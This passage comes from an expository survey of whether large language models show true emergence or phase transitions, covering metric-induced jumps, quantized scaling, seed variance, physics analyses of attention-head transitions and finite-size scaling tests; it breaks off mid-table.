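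Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter requirement, a summary theory with few variables, but the map that leads to those variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Carroll and Parola call emergence direct when the map has a short formula, as density does, and incompressible when it doesn't. Their example of incompressible emergence is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern that travels across the grid. Its definition is hardly shorter than a list of the cells involved, but its motion is easy to predict once someone has found it. Likewise, a carry in addition would still count as a carry if it were spread over thousands of nodes.

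This affects how to read recent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which the AI company Anthropic found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the mechanisms of one of its models. If the graph is large because simple variables are hard to locate among the neurons, the model may still show emergence in their sense. If it is large because even the best description needs thousands of variables, the model fails their test. The wording suggests the second reading but does not settle it. Havlík cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that as a large language model trains, the routes that examples take through it become less random and more alike. That is a sign of internal reorganisation, but it does not identify a variable that predicts the model's answers. Neither result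 meets the critics' demand, and the syntax study still comes closer to doing so.

Carroll and Parola's scheme compares two descriptions of one system, whereas Steinhardt compares systems of different sizes. He needs a description that applies only above a certain size. Carroll and Parola mention this possibility only in passing, when they note that a summary theory can have a limited domain and that fluid mechanics emerges from the theory of moving particles only when there are enough particles. Large language models would be different in this sense if a description such as "adds column by column and carries" were true only of models above a certain size. Test scores cannot establish that, so researchers would have to look for the carrying step inside models of several sizes and see where it first appears.

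## The case that the jumps come from how performance is measured

Critics such as Krakauer and colleagues accept that scores jump but deny that a jump is enough to show emergence. Other critics doubt that the jumps are real. Most of the disputed examples come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which by McKenzie's count had more than 5,500 citations four years later.

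### The curves of 2022

Wei and colleagues adapt their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and trace it to Anderson's essay. For language models, they narrow it to abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays flat at the level of guessing, then rises well above it. They call this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems, although physicists define the term without reference to what anyone foresaw.

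"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected published results for five families of models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings where GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, Google's PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

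The best-known curve, which Krakauer and colleagues also cite, is for three-digit addition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, credit it to Ganguli and colleagues and give a third data point. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, compared with 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that factors other than size can affect when an ability appears. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They offered better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They also suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, which became the main objection to their paper.

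### Scoring the whole answer

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) calculated how scoring could produce these jumps. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

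| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, and errors on each token are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent adds less than 3 points to the score. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds 55. A small test can also hide a weak ability, because a model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten, and will seem to lack it altogether.

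In the general version, the average penalty per token falls as a power of the model's size N, so it equals (c/N)^s for some constants c and s. The chance of getting a token right is e to the minus this penalty, and an answer of L tokens is perfect with probability

e^(−L · (c/N)^s)

Schaeffer and colleagues say that tokens are not really independent and that they chose the power law only for illustration.

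The formula nevertheless fits the addition curve well. The negative logarithm of the accuracy is L · (c/N)^s, the penalty for the whole answer, which should fall as a power of model size however long the answer is. The penalty is 4.6 at 6 billion parameters and 2.5 at 13 billion, so s is about 0.78. Extrapolating to 175 billion parameters gives a penalty of 0.34 and an accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with the actual 80 per cent. A straight line through the two smaller models on the usual graph of accuracy against the logarithm of size would have predicted 32 per cent.

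This forecast was made after the fact and rests on two models, one of which was nearly always wrong. If that model's true accuracy was 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the forecast becomes 81 or 63 per cent. Still, anyone using the right formula could have roughly predicted the most famous supposedly unpredictable jump from the smaller models' results.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Graphs of ability against scale usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The addition jump occurs between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold increase. That gap is 3.4 times as wide as the gap between 6 and 13 billion on a logarithmic axis, but 23 times as wide on an ordinary axis.

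The choice of horizontal axis changes the shape of the curve. Accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size over the first gap between model sizes and 19 over the second, so the curve turns sharply upwards on a logarithmic axis. Per billion parameters, accuracy rises by 1 point over the first gap and 0.44 over the second, so on a linear axis the curve is already flattening where the jump is supposed to be.

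The logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice, because developers increase scale by multiples and loss follows a power law. But a phase transition in the strict sense would not depend on that choice, because smoothly stretching an axis cannot create or remove a singularity. The magnetisation of a mean-field magnet, for example, has a kink at the critical temperature whether it is plotted against temperature or the logarithm of temperature.

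The formula for accuracy on whole answers has no singularity at any answer length. Making the answer longer has the same effect as increasing c, which shifts the curve towards bigger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. By contrast, the response of a block of locked spins gets steeper as the block grows. If Schaeffer and colleagues' formula is right, the rise in accuracy is a crossover.

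The vertical axis can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale to show that it improves smoothly. Berti and colleagues object that on that scale the largest model's rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent takes up only one division of the graph, and that a rise of this size is still a jump.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

Their first experiment tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only fully correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated enough additional test questions,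 even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, where at most five of the 39 preferred scoring methods ever produced a jump. Two of those methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had listed by hand, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores come from these two methods. One is exact match, which requires the whole answer. The other gives a mark on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option 24 per cent and the best wrong option 26 per cent scores zero, but moving two percentage points from the wrong option to the correct one earns the full mark. When the researchers used the Brier score, which depends on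 the probabilities themselves, to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. Networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but their performance appeared to jump when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff. Transformers that labelled handwritten characters seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to label several in a row correctly to score. These results show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created the ones in language models.

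"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that anyone who searches through enough results will find a few abrupt jumps that are due to chance. More than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million).

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, saying that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

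### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had already done a version of this test. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped, they measured loss on the correct answers, and in all six the loss fell even at sizes where the usual score stayed near chance. On the three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the loss also had an "elbow" at the size where the score took off, so improvement seems to have sped up there.

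They also rescored three tasks with methods that give partial credit, including BLEU, the translation score behind Steinhardt's best example, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is a sharp measure. It takes the geometric mean of the overlap in single words and in runs of two, three and four words, so a translation with no matching run of four scores zero however many of its words are right. In their simulations, BLEU fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 per cent. Using a partial-credit measure is therefore not enough to rule out their explanation, and Steinhardt's rise from 5 to 25 BLEU is weaker evidence than it appeared.

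A smooth improvement in loss can also mislead, because loss can fall without a model getting better at identifying right answers. Suppose a model cannot tell right from wrong on a set of two-option questions and puts 99 per cent on one option at random. Its average loss is 2.3. A larger model that is no better at telling them apart but gives each option 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. Its Brier score also improves, from 0.49 to 0.25 (lower is better). Wei and colleagues found signs of this in LaMDA. On the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave less extreme probabilities, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together until a certain size, at which they separated and the score rose. Part of the gradual progress on such tasks may therefore come from less extreme probabilities, with the ability to identify the right answer appearing later.

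Edit distance has a similar weakness. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, it gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 less than the correct sum, 9724. A model can therefore get partial credit for an answer that resembles the correct one without being able to add.

Berti and colleagues report two studies in which jumps remained under continuous measures. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. As training went on, scores on four tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a threshold, then rose quickly. The threshold was about the same for each model size, and on two multiple-choice exams the rapid rise also appeared under the Brier score. This suggests that loss is a better control parameter than size. Loss is not a complete one,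 though, because Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same loss on general text but very different abilities.

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss itself. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a learner that divides its limited capacity optimally among the kinds of text. This is the best evidence in the survey against the measurement explanation, because the loss is continuous and the researchers varied the control parameter themselves.

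### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Loss could fall smoothly even if a model learns everything in jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, 2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might be one fact or one procedure, and a model either has it or lacks it. Larger models learn more of them, starting with those that help most often.

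"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the frequency with which the k-th quantum is useful is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The loss on a token that needs a particular quantum is high before the model learns that quantum and low afterwards. A model with the first n quanta therefore still has a high loss on all tokens that need a later one. The frequencies of those later quanta add up to an amount roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so the jumps alone produce a scaling law in which the loss above its minimum falls as size to the power −α.

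A test of the mechanism used a task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even, and a separate signal indicates which three bits count. With α set to 0.4, the hundredth subtask appears about 630 times less often than the first. Small networks with one hidden layer solved each subtask only above a certain network size or amount of data, and these thresholds were generally lower for more frequent subtasks. The average loss, meanwhile, fell along a power law.

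Real language models fit this picture only in part. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million individual tokens in the Pythia family of models, which vary in size. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that these tokens need several quanta, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They had only one training run for each size, so a sharp drop on a single token could also be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports their account by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but in its model networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

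In the Pythia models, average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, compared with about 0.78 for the penalty on sums in the calculation above. The exponent for arithmetic can therefore be about nine times that for average loss, which makes average loss a poor guide to particular abilities, as Ganguli and colleagues argued. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a better guide would be how often a skill helps to predict the training text, which can be estimated before the jump appears.

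Schaeffer and colleagues call the quantisation idea very interesting and worth more study. The two accounts are consistent on most test scores but differ on single tokens, where progress is smooth in Schaeffer and colleagues' model and happens in steps in Michaud and colleagues'. Training many models of each size would help distinguish between them.

### Repeating the training

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results from 200 to 250 small transformers trained at each size, identical except for their random starting points, and tested on counting and addition problems longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that succeeded and those that failed. Performance on the same task jumped suddenly or rose smoothly, depending on which runs the researchers picked.

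Training only one model at each size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a training run has a 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance of success at three successive sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model of each size will see a single clean switch from failure to success 64 per cent of the time. Published curves for large models nearly always have one run per size, because each run is expensive.

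Berti and colleagues describe a second part of this work on more realistic models. The researchers reset part of two Qwen language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and continued their training 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. The two clusters remained when they measured loss per token, and the continuous measure sometimes revealed a failing group that accuracy had hidden. So for each run the difference between success and failure is real, while the probability of success changes gradually with size. (A magnet below its critical temperature also ends up in one of two states. Whether the clusters sharpen with size, as a magnet's do, is a question for finite-size scaling.)

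*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the result to training time. Researchers examined ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using copies saved throughout training. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task, and the timing differed from run to run. These models are much smaller than GPT-3, and their abilities appeared sharply over the course of training, not as model size increased.

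In the largest survey of finished models, which Berti and colleagues summarise, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 openly available models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. All twelve performance curves were continuous, with no sharp jumps. Many rose and fell in waves, and gains became unreliable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. This counts against a universal threshold for any of these abilities. It is weaker evidence about individual model families, because different developers train on different data, and jumps at many different sizes would average out to a smooth curve, as the 500 subtasks do.

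Abrupt changes during training aren't always improvements. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked the difference between the probabilities a model gave to right and wrong answers on a specially chosen set of tests. This difference swung back and forth during training, while scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. Scoring can't explain the swings, because the difference in probabilities is the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

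Some recent papers use the language of phase transitions with much weaker evidence. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a single model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and saw a transition in statistics of its vocabulary that did not appear in the loss. This result doesn't rely on a logarithmic axis, but the jump still depends on the chosen measure, which is the main objection. Samuel Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports that a model's internal states during legal reasoning occupy 501 dimensions at 8 billion parameters and 274 at 70 billion, while those for mathematics do not change. He calls this crystallisation, but two sizes aren't enough to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

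### New behaviour without a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about the sharpness and unpredictability of the jumps, and it doesn't rule out that larger models gain new abilities. A model that gets 80 per cent of sums right can do something useful that a model at 1 per cent cannot, even if accuracy improves smoothly between them.

For many purposes the whole answer has to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a person who asks for a sum wants every digit to be correct. When a task has many steps, a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly raise the success rate on the whole task. A model that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time finishes a task of 100 independent steps 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Scoring each step is better for forecasting, but scoring the whole task better shows what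 the model can do now. A harmful ability that takes many steps could therefore go from almost useless to reliable in a short time, as Steinhardt feared. People could see this coming by measuring the steps, but only if they knew in advance which steps to measure, and nobody can know that for an ability they have not thought of.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes several checks for claims of emergence, including continuous scores, varied prompts, questions sorted by difficulty, and prompts without worked examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that only two tasks, one dependent on memory and the other on grammar, still showed an emergent ability when the prompts had no worked examples. This result may not hold for the stronger models that have appeared since.

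None of these checks identifies what changed inside the model. Like Krakauer and colleagues, Berti and colleagues ask for evidence of internal changes, and they say that researchers have looked for an internal mechanism behind only a handful of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the newer experiments and similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others, and that it is still unknown which of the others reflect a real change of mechanism.

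## A transition calculated for an attention network

Physicists have calculated what changes inside one small piece of a transformer, which quantity drives the change, and whether the change is a jump. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a network that learns to copy the previous token in a sequence. This copying is the first half of a mechanism that appears abruptly in language models and helps them learn from their prompts.

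### Attention and induction heads

An attention head lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The head gives every token in the passage a score, converts the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If 25 tokens have equal scores, each gets 4 per cent of the weight. If one token scores 3 higher than the rest, it gets about 46 per cent.

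An induction head continues patterns that occurred earlier in the passage. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again, the induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next one, so that "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". The induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" when "Mrs" reappears. This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences.

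Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The models' ability to learn from context, measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, improved in the same window. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Since loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The change caused a visible bump in the average loss, where changes in most individual abilities would not show. Olsson and colleagues called the change a "phase change" and compared it to melting ice.

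The gap ended up about the same in models of many sizes, except that models with one layer never developed induction heads, because one layer cannot chain two heads. The researchers then altered the attention mechanism so that a head could find a token by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. After this change, one-layer models also learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all learning from context.

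The evidence for large models is only correlational. The researchers had as few as 15 training snapshots for some models, and they accept that another change might have caused both the induction heads and the better use of context. They also did not calculate whether the change they observed would become a true phase transition in an infinitely large system or remain a crossover.

### From weights to a landscape

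Lavie and colleagues isolate the first step of this mechanism, in which a head attends to the previous token. Their inputs are sequences of 25 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. The correct output at each position is the token just before it, or the last token in the case of the first position. The network has one layer with one attention head, and the control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

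The theory calculates which attention patterns are most probable after the network has seen P examples, without following training step by step. It starts from a distribution over the weights in which large values are rare, then gives more probability to weights whose outputs match the correct answers, allowing for some noise. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution that takes the data into account. Many different settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern, so Lavie and colleagues add up their probabilities. They can do this on paper because the network's internal vectors are very long, and averages over so many dimensions hardly vary.

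The negative logarithm of this total is called the action, and the attention pattern with the lowest action is the most probable. Like a magnet's free energy, the action accounts for how many microscopic arrangements produce the same large-scale state.

An attention pattern here is a table of 25 by 25 numbers. The symmetry of the task picks out two simple patterns: even attention to all tokens and attention only to the previous token. The strengths of these patterns are the two order parameters, and in the experiments they described the softmax network's attention almost perfectly. They provide the order parameter that Bialek asked for, and two numbers in place of 625 are the kind of shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues want.

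### Why the deepest valley switches

With softmax attention, the weights in each row of the table must add up to 1, so one number is enough. Call it w, the weight on the previous token. The other 24 tokens share the rest equally. The formula below takes the sequence length, vocabulary and noise level from the experiments and sets the scales of the network's weights to 1, which reproduces the thresholds that Lavie and colleagues give for linear attention. Apart from a constant factor, the height of the landscape is then

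0.961·x² − (P/37.5)·B

where x = ln(24w/(1 − w)) and B = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²/24 + 6/P).

Here x is how far the previous token's score must exceed the others for that token to get attention weight w. High scores require large network parameters, which are rare under the starting distribution, so x² is a penalty. B is roughly the share of the correct answer that the network can reproduce with this pattern. The benefit is multiplied by P because every example adds evidence.

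The cost and the benefit grow at different rates. When w is close to 4 per cent, the 24 irrelevant tokens together outweigh the previous one, so slightly more attention to the previous token barely improves the output. As w grows, the benefit rises steeply, then levels off because B cannot exceed 1. The landscape can therefore have one valley near even attention and another where the network copies.

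| Weight on the previous token | Height at 200 examples | Height at 276 examples | Height at 350 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| 6% | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| 11% | 0.28 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| 19% | 0.81 | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| 25% | 1.28 | −0.12 | −1.50 |
| 40% | 3.22 | 1.40 | −0.38 |

At 200 examples, the only valley is near even attention. At 276, there are two equally deep valleys, at about 6 and 19 per cent, with a low ridge between them. At 350, only the copying valley is left. The landscape changes smoothly, but the most probable pattern jumps from 6 to 19 per cent at around 276 examples, which makes this a first-order transition.

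The jump is sharp because, at the settings of the experiments, the probability of a pattern is proportional to e raised to −375 times its height. At 270 examples, the bottom of the even valley is more than 10^11 times as probable as the bottom of the copying valley. At 280, the bottom of the copying valley is more probable by a factor of more than 10^7. The 375 comes from the sequence length and a scale factor. In the theory's limit it goes to infinity, and the switch becomes a true discontinuity. Similarly, a block of locked spins switches more sharply as it grows.

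Lavie and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the threshold, which grows roughly as L(ln L)² for sequences of length L and a small vocabulary. The logarithm appears because the previous token has to outscore L − 1 others, and the score this requires grows as ln L. They infer that copying in a softmax network would appear without any earlier signal, although their formula predicts roughly where.

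This network's weights vary continuously, unlike the binary perceptron's, but it still jumps. The result is less certain than the perceptron's because it relies on a physicist's approximations rather than a mathematical proof.

### The same task with linear attention

Researchers often study linear attention, which uses the scores directly (divided by the sequence length) instead of passing them through softmax. Linear attention is easier to analyse, and its weights can be negative or zero. On the same copying task, this change produces a different kind of transition.

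With few examples, the linear network does not use its attention at all. At a critical number of examples, even attention begins to grow continuously from zero. The network now averages over the sequence, so it knows how often each token occurs but not which came just before. This is a second-order transition, and near it the action has the form

(r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴

where m is the strength of even attention, u is positive, and r falls as examples accumulate. While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r is negative, there are two equally low points, at m = ±√(−r/u), so m grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as in the mean-field magnet.

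The two signs come from a symmetry. Reversing the signs of both the attention weights and the output weights in a linear network leaves its answers unchanged. At the threshold the network settles on one sign, which breaks the symmetry as a magnet does when it cools. A softmax network lacks this symmetry because its attention weights cannot be negative.

Copying grows later, starting at around 322 examples according to the theory, and gradually replaces even attention. Lavie and colleagues show that this apparent second transition is a crossover. The symmetry has already broken, and the two patterns are not independent. Even attention puts 4 per cent of its weight on the previous token, so its growth also increases copying slightly. In a simplified model with two order parameters, they found that two separate transitions can occur only if this link is exactly zero. Any link smooths out the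 second one, although the change can still be fast and come with large fluctuations.

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First change | Jump from nearly even attention to copying | Even attention grows continuously from zero |
| Type | First-order transition | Second-order transition |
| Later change | Copying sharpens | Copying gradually replaces even attention |
| Type of the later change | No further transition | Crossover |

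### How the predictions were checked

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. Each network used 10,000-dimensional vectors. They first trained the networks with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent. They then sampled from the posterior by continuing the training with tiny steps and random noise. This method reaches the theoretical distribution if it runs long enough.

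In the softmax networks, the loss dropped sharply near 300 examples, and both order parameters followed the predicted curves. In the linear networks, evenly spread attention appeared first, and copying took over gradually beyond about 400 examples. When the researchers varied sequence length and vocabulary size, the predicted boundaries followed the changes in loss. Because the loss is a continuous measure of error, the drop in the softmax networks cannot come from all-or-nothing scoring.

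Theory and experiment do not fully agree for linear attention. The theory predicts the second-order transition at about 23 examples, but the account of the experiments places it at about 100, and Lavie and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The two checks are also less independent than they look, because the sampling runs started from the solutions that Adam had found. The noise should eventually erase the effect of the starting point, but a run that is too short may stay in the minimum where it began. Ordinary training can also get stuck. Every softmax run reached the lowest minimum, but some of the linear networks trained with Adam ended in a poorer one than the theory predicts. The researchers left those runs out of the results, selecting runs by their loss and not by their agreement with the theory.

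The training-set sizes nearest the transition, 275 and 300, were also too far apart to show a jump directly. A steep but continuous rise between them would have produced much the same graph. By the formula above, the even valley becomes shallower than the copying valley at about 276 examples but only disappears at about 297. Between those sizes the even valley is metastable, and a network could remain in it. Runs at several sizes in that range, started from both patterns, would show whether two stable states coexist, which is characteristic of a first-order transition.

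The work does establish that the attention function can determine the type of transition, because the task, the data and the rest of the network were the same in both cases. Language models commonly use softmax, so the result may explain why induction heads appear abruptly in them.

This is only a possible explanation, because the theory covers a single head in one layer, trained on random tokens with labelled answers. It also assumes vectors of infinite length and enough noise for the training set to represent all possible sequences. An induction head needs two layers and develops while a model learns to predict text. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer network the natural next step, but do not know whether a second layer would change the type of transition. They also vary the number of examples and train each network to the end, whereas Olsson and colleagues watched single models during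 training.

### Other transitions in attention

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, had earlier found a transition between attention based on tokens' positions and attention based on their meanings. They trained a single attention layer to imitate a target rule that mixed the two. The control parameter was the number of training examples divided by the number of entries in each token's vector.

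They found two minima of the training loss. In one, the learned weights line up with the markers of position and not at all with the direction that carries meaning, and in the other the reverse is true. The positional minimum is lower until the amount of data passes a threshold, after which the semantic minimum is lower and the error on new data falls noticeably. The more the rule depends on position, the more data the semantic solution needs. In the case they examined most closely, the attention layer did worse below the threshold than a simple linear layer, even though the linear layer could use only positions.

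However, training is not guaranteed to find the lower minimum. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional vectors, Cui and colleagues reached the predicted minima by starting gradient descent close to them, which for the semantic minimum meant starting from the answer. From random starting points, training reached one minimum or the other, or got stuck elsewhere. The calculation also assumes, without proof, that an associated algorithm converges.

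In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) asked when several heads take on different jobs. They trained a small version of the language model BERT from scratch on text collections of different sizes, with five runs for each size. To test whether heads had specialised in grammar, they measured how often the best head attended from a word to the word it depends on. This accuracy rose sharply over a range of dataset sizes, where the error also changed abruptly.

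They then solved a simplified model in which several heads must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. As the number of examples per dimension grows, heads align with the hidden features of the data at exact thresholds, where the error has a kink or jump. Heads align with the strongest features first, and each weaker one needs more data. This resembles the sequence of quanta that Michaud and colleagues proposed, but here the steps follow from a calculation. The calculation uses the replica method, with an assumption that nobody has proved for this kind of network. The match with BERT is only a similarity between curves, because the researchers did not predict the size at which BERT's heads would specialise.

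The model also helps to interpret the division of labour among heads that Rosner and colleagues described as broken symmetry. With little data and only weak limits on the size of the weights, the heads become different because they fit different accidents of the training set. This breaks the symmetry between them, but they learn no feature that helps on new data. Differences between heads are therefore not enough to show that a network has organised itself usefully.

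### How many tasks a model needs

Another group of calculations concerns learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers train a transformer on many small regression problems, each with a hidden rule, and test whether it can work out a new rule from a few examples. The control parameter is the number of different rules seen in training. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), experiments found a critical number of rules below which the network behaves as if every problem must follow a rule it already knows, and above which it behaves like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can fit a new rule.

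Yue Lu and colleagues later derived such a threshold for linear attention, where the change is a second-order transition. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places it where the number of training rules equals the number of input dimensions. This is roughly because, with fewer rules than dimensions, some directions occur in no rule, so the network learns nothing about them. The same work found that the transition persists when the training rules are related to one another, and that its position does not depend on which rules appear in the test. As in Hopfield's network, size matters only relative to the variety of the data.

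*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives an exact solution for how the weights of a linear attention network change during training, not only for their final state. The solution predicts individual training runs. It builds on a description in which the network's weights act as the spins of a spin glass and the training data set the couplings between them. In Hopfield's network, by contrast, the weights are the couplings.

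The ability to learn from context can also be temporary. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies a solvable model trained on documents that mix hidden topics. When the number of topics is above a threshold, the model first learns a general method that infers each document's mixture from the document itself. With more training data, it switches to a specialised solution that has learned the topics themselves. The general method lasts longer when there are more topics. Testing this model for learning from context only at the end of training could miss a stage in which it was the main strategy.

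## Testing trained networks with the physicists' own methods

A single steep curve cannot show that a trained network went through a phase transition, because a crossover can produce the same curve. Physicists tell the two apart using finite-size scaling, and some researchers have tried all or part of that method on trained networks.

### Two quantities on one axis

Temperature and the number of spins are separate quantities in a magnet, so a physicist can plot one curve against temperature, then another for a hundred times as many spins, and check whether the change is steeper in the larger system. A plot of a language model's ability against its scale doesn't allow this comparison, because its horizontal axis is already the size of the system.

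Adding neurons to a Hopfield network that stores a fixed number of patterns also lowers its load, the number of patterns per neuron, which is the control parameter. Recall therefore appears abruptly as the network grows, and an experimenter could mistakenly attribute it to size alone. To separate the two effects, the experimenter would test networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons, each at loads between 0.10 and 0.18. Recall would fail near the same load in every network, and more sharply in the larger ones.

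In a language model, model size can serve as either the size variable or the control parameter, but not both. If it is the control parameter, something else, such as the number of tasks, must serve as the size. In the experiment that trained small transformers many times at each size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. To find out whether this gradual rise is a rounded-off transition, an experimenter could fix the model size, vary the amount of training data, and record the range of data over which the share of successful runs climbs from 20 to 80 per cent. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the range, as a fraction of the threshold, keeps shrinking towards zero, as in a transition, or settles at some width, as in a crossover.

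### Finite-size scaling, step by step

The procedure is a series of tests, and a claim can fail any of them. The researcher first chooses a size variable and an order parameter. Increasing the size variable must make the system larger without changing what kind of system it is.

The next step looks for a point that all sizes share. Physicists often use the Binder cumulant, a ratio that describes the shape of the order parameter's fluctuations:

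U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for an average over many measurements of m. If m follows a bell curve centered on zero, ⟨m⁴⟩ is exactly three times the square of ⟨m²⟩, and U is 0. If m is always either +0.5 or −0.5, the fraction is one third and U is 2/3. As a magnet grows, U therefore approaches 0 above the critical temperature and 2/3 below it. At the critical temperature, U approaches a value in between. The table gives U for the mean-field magnet.

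| Temperature (critical = 1) | 10,000 spins | 1,000,000 spins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
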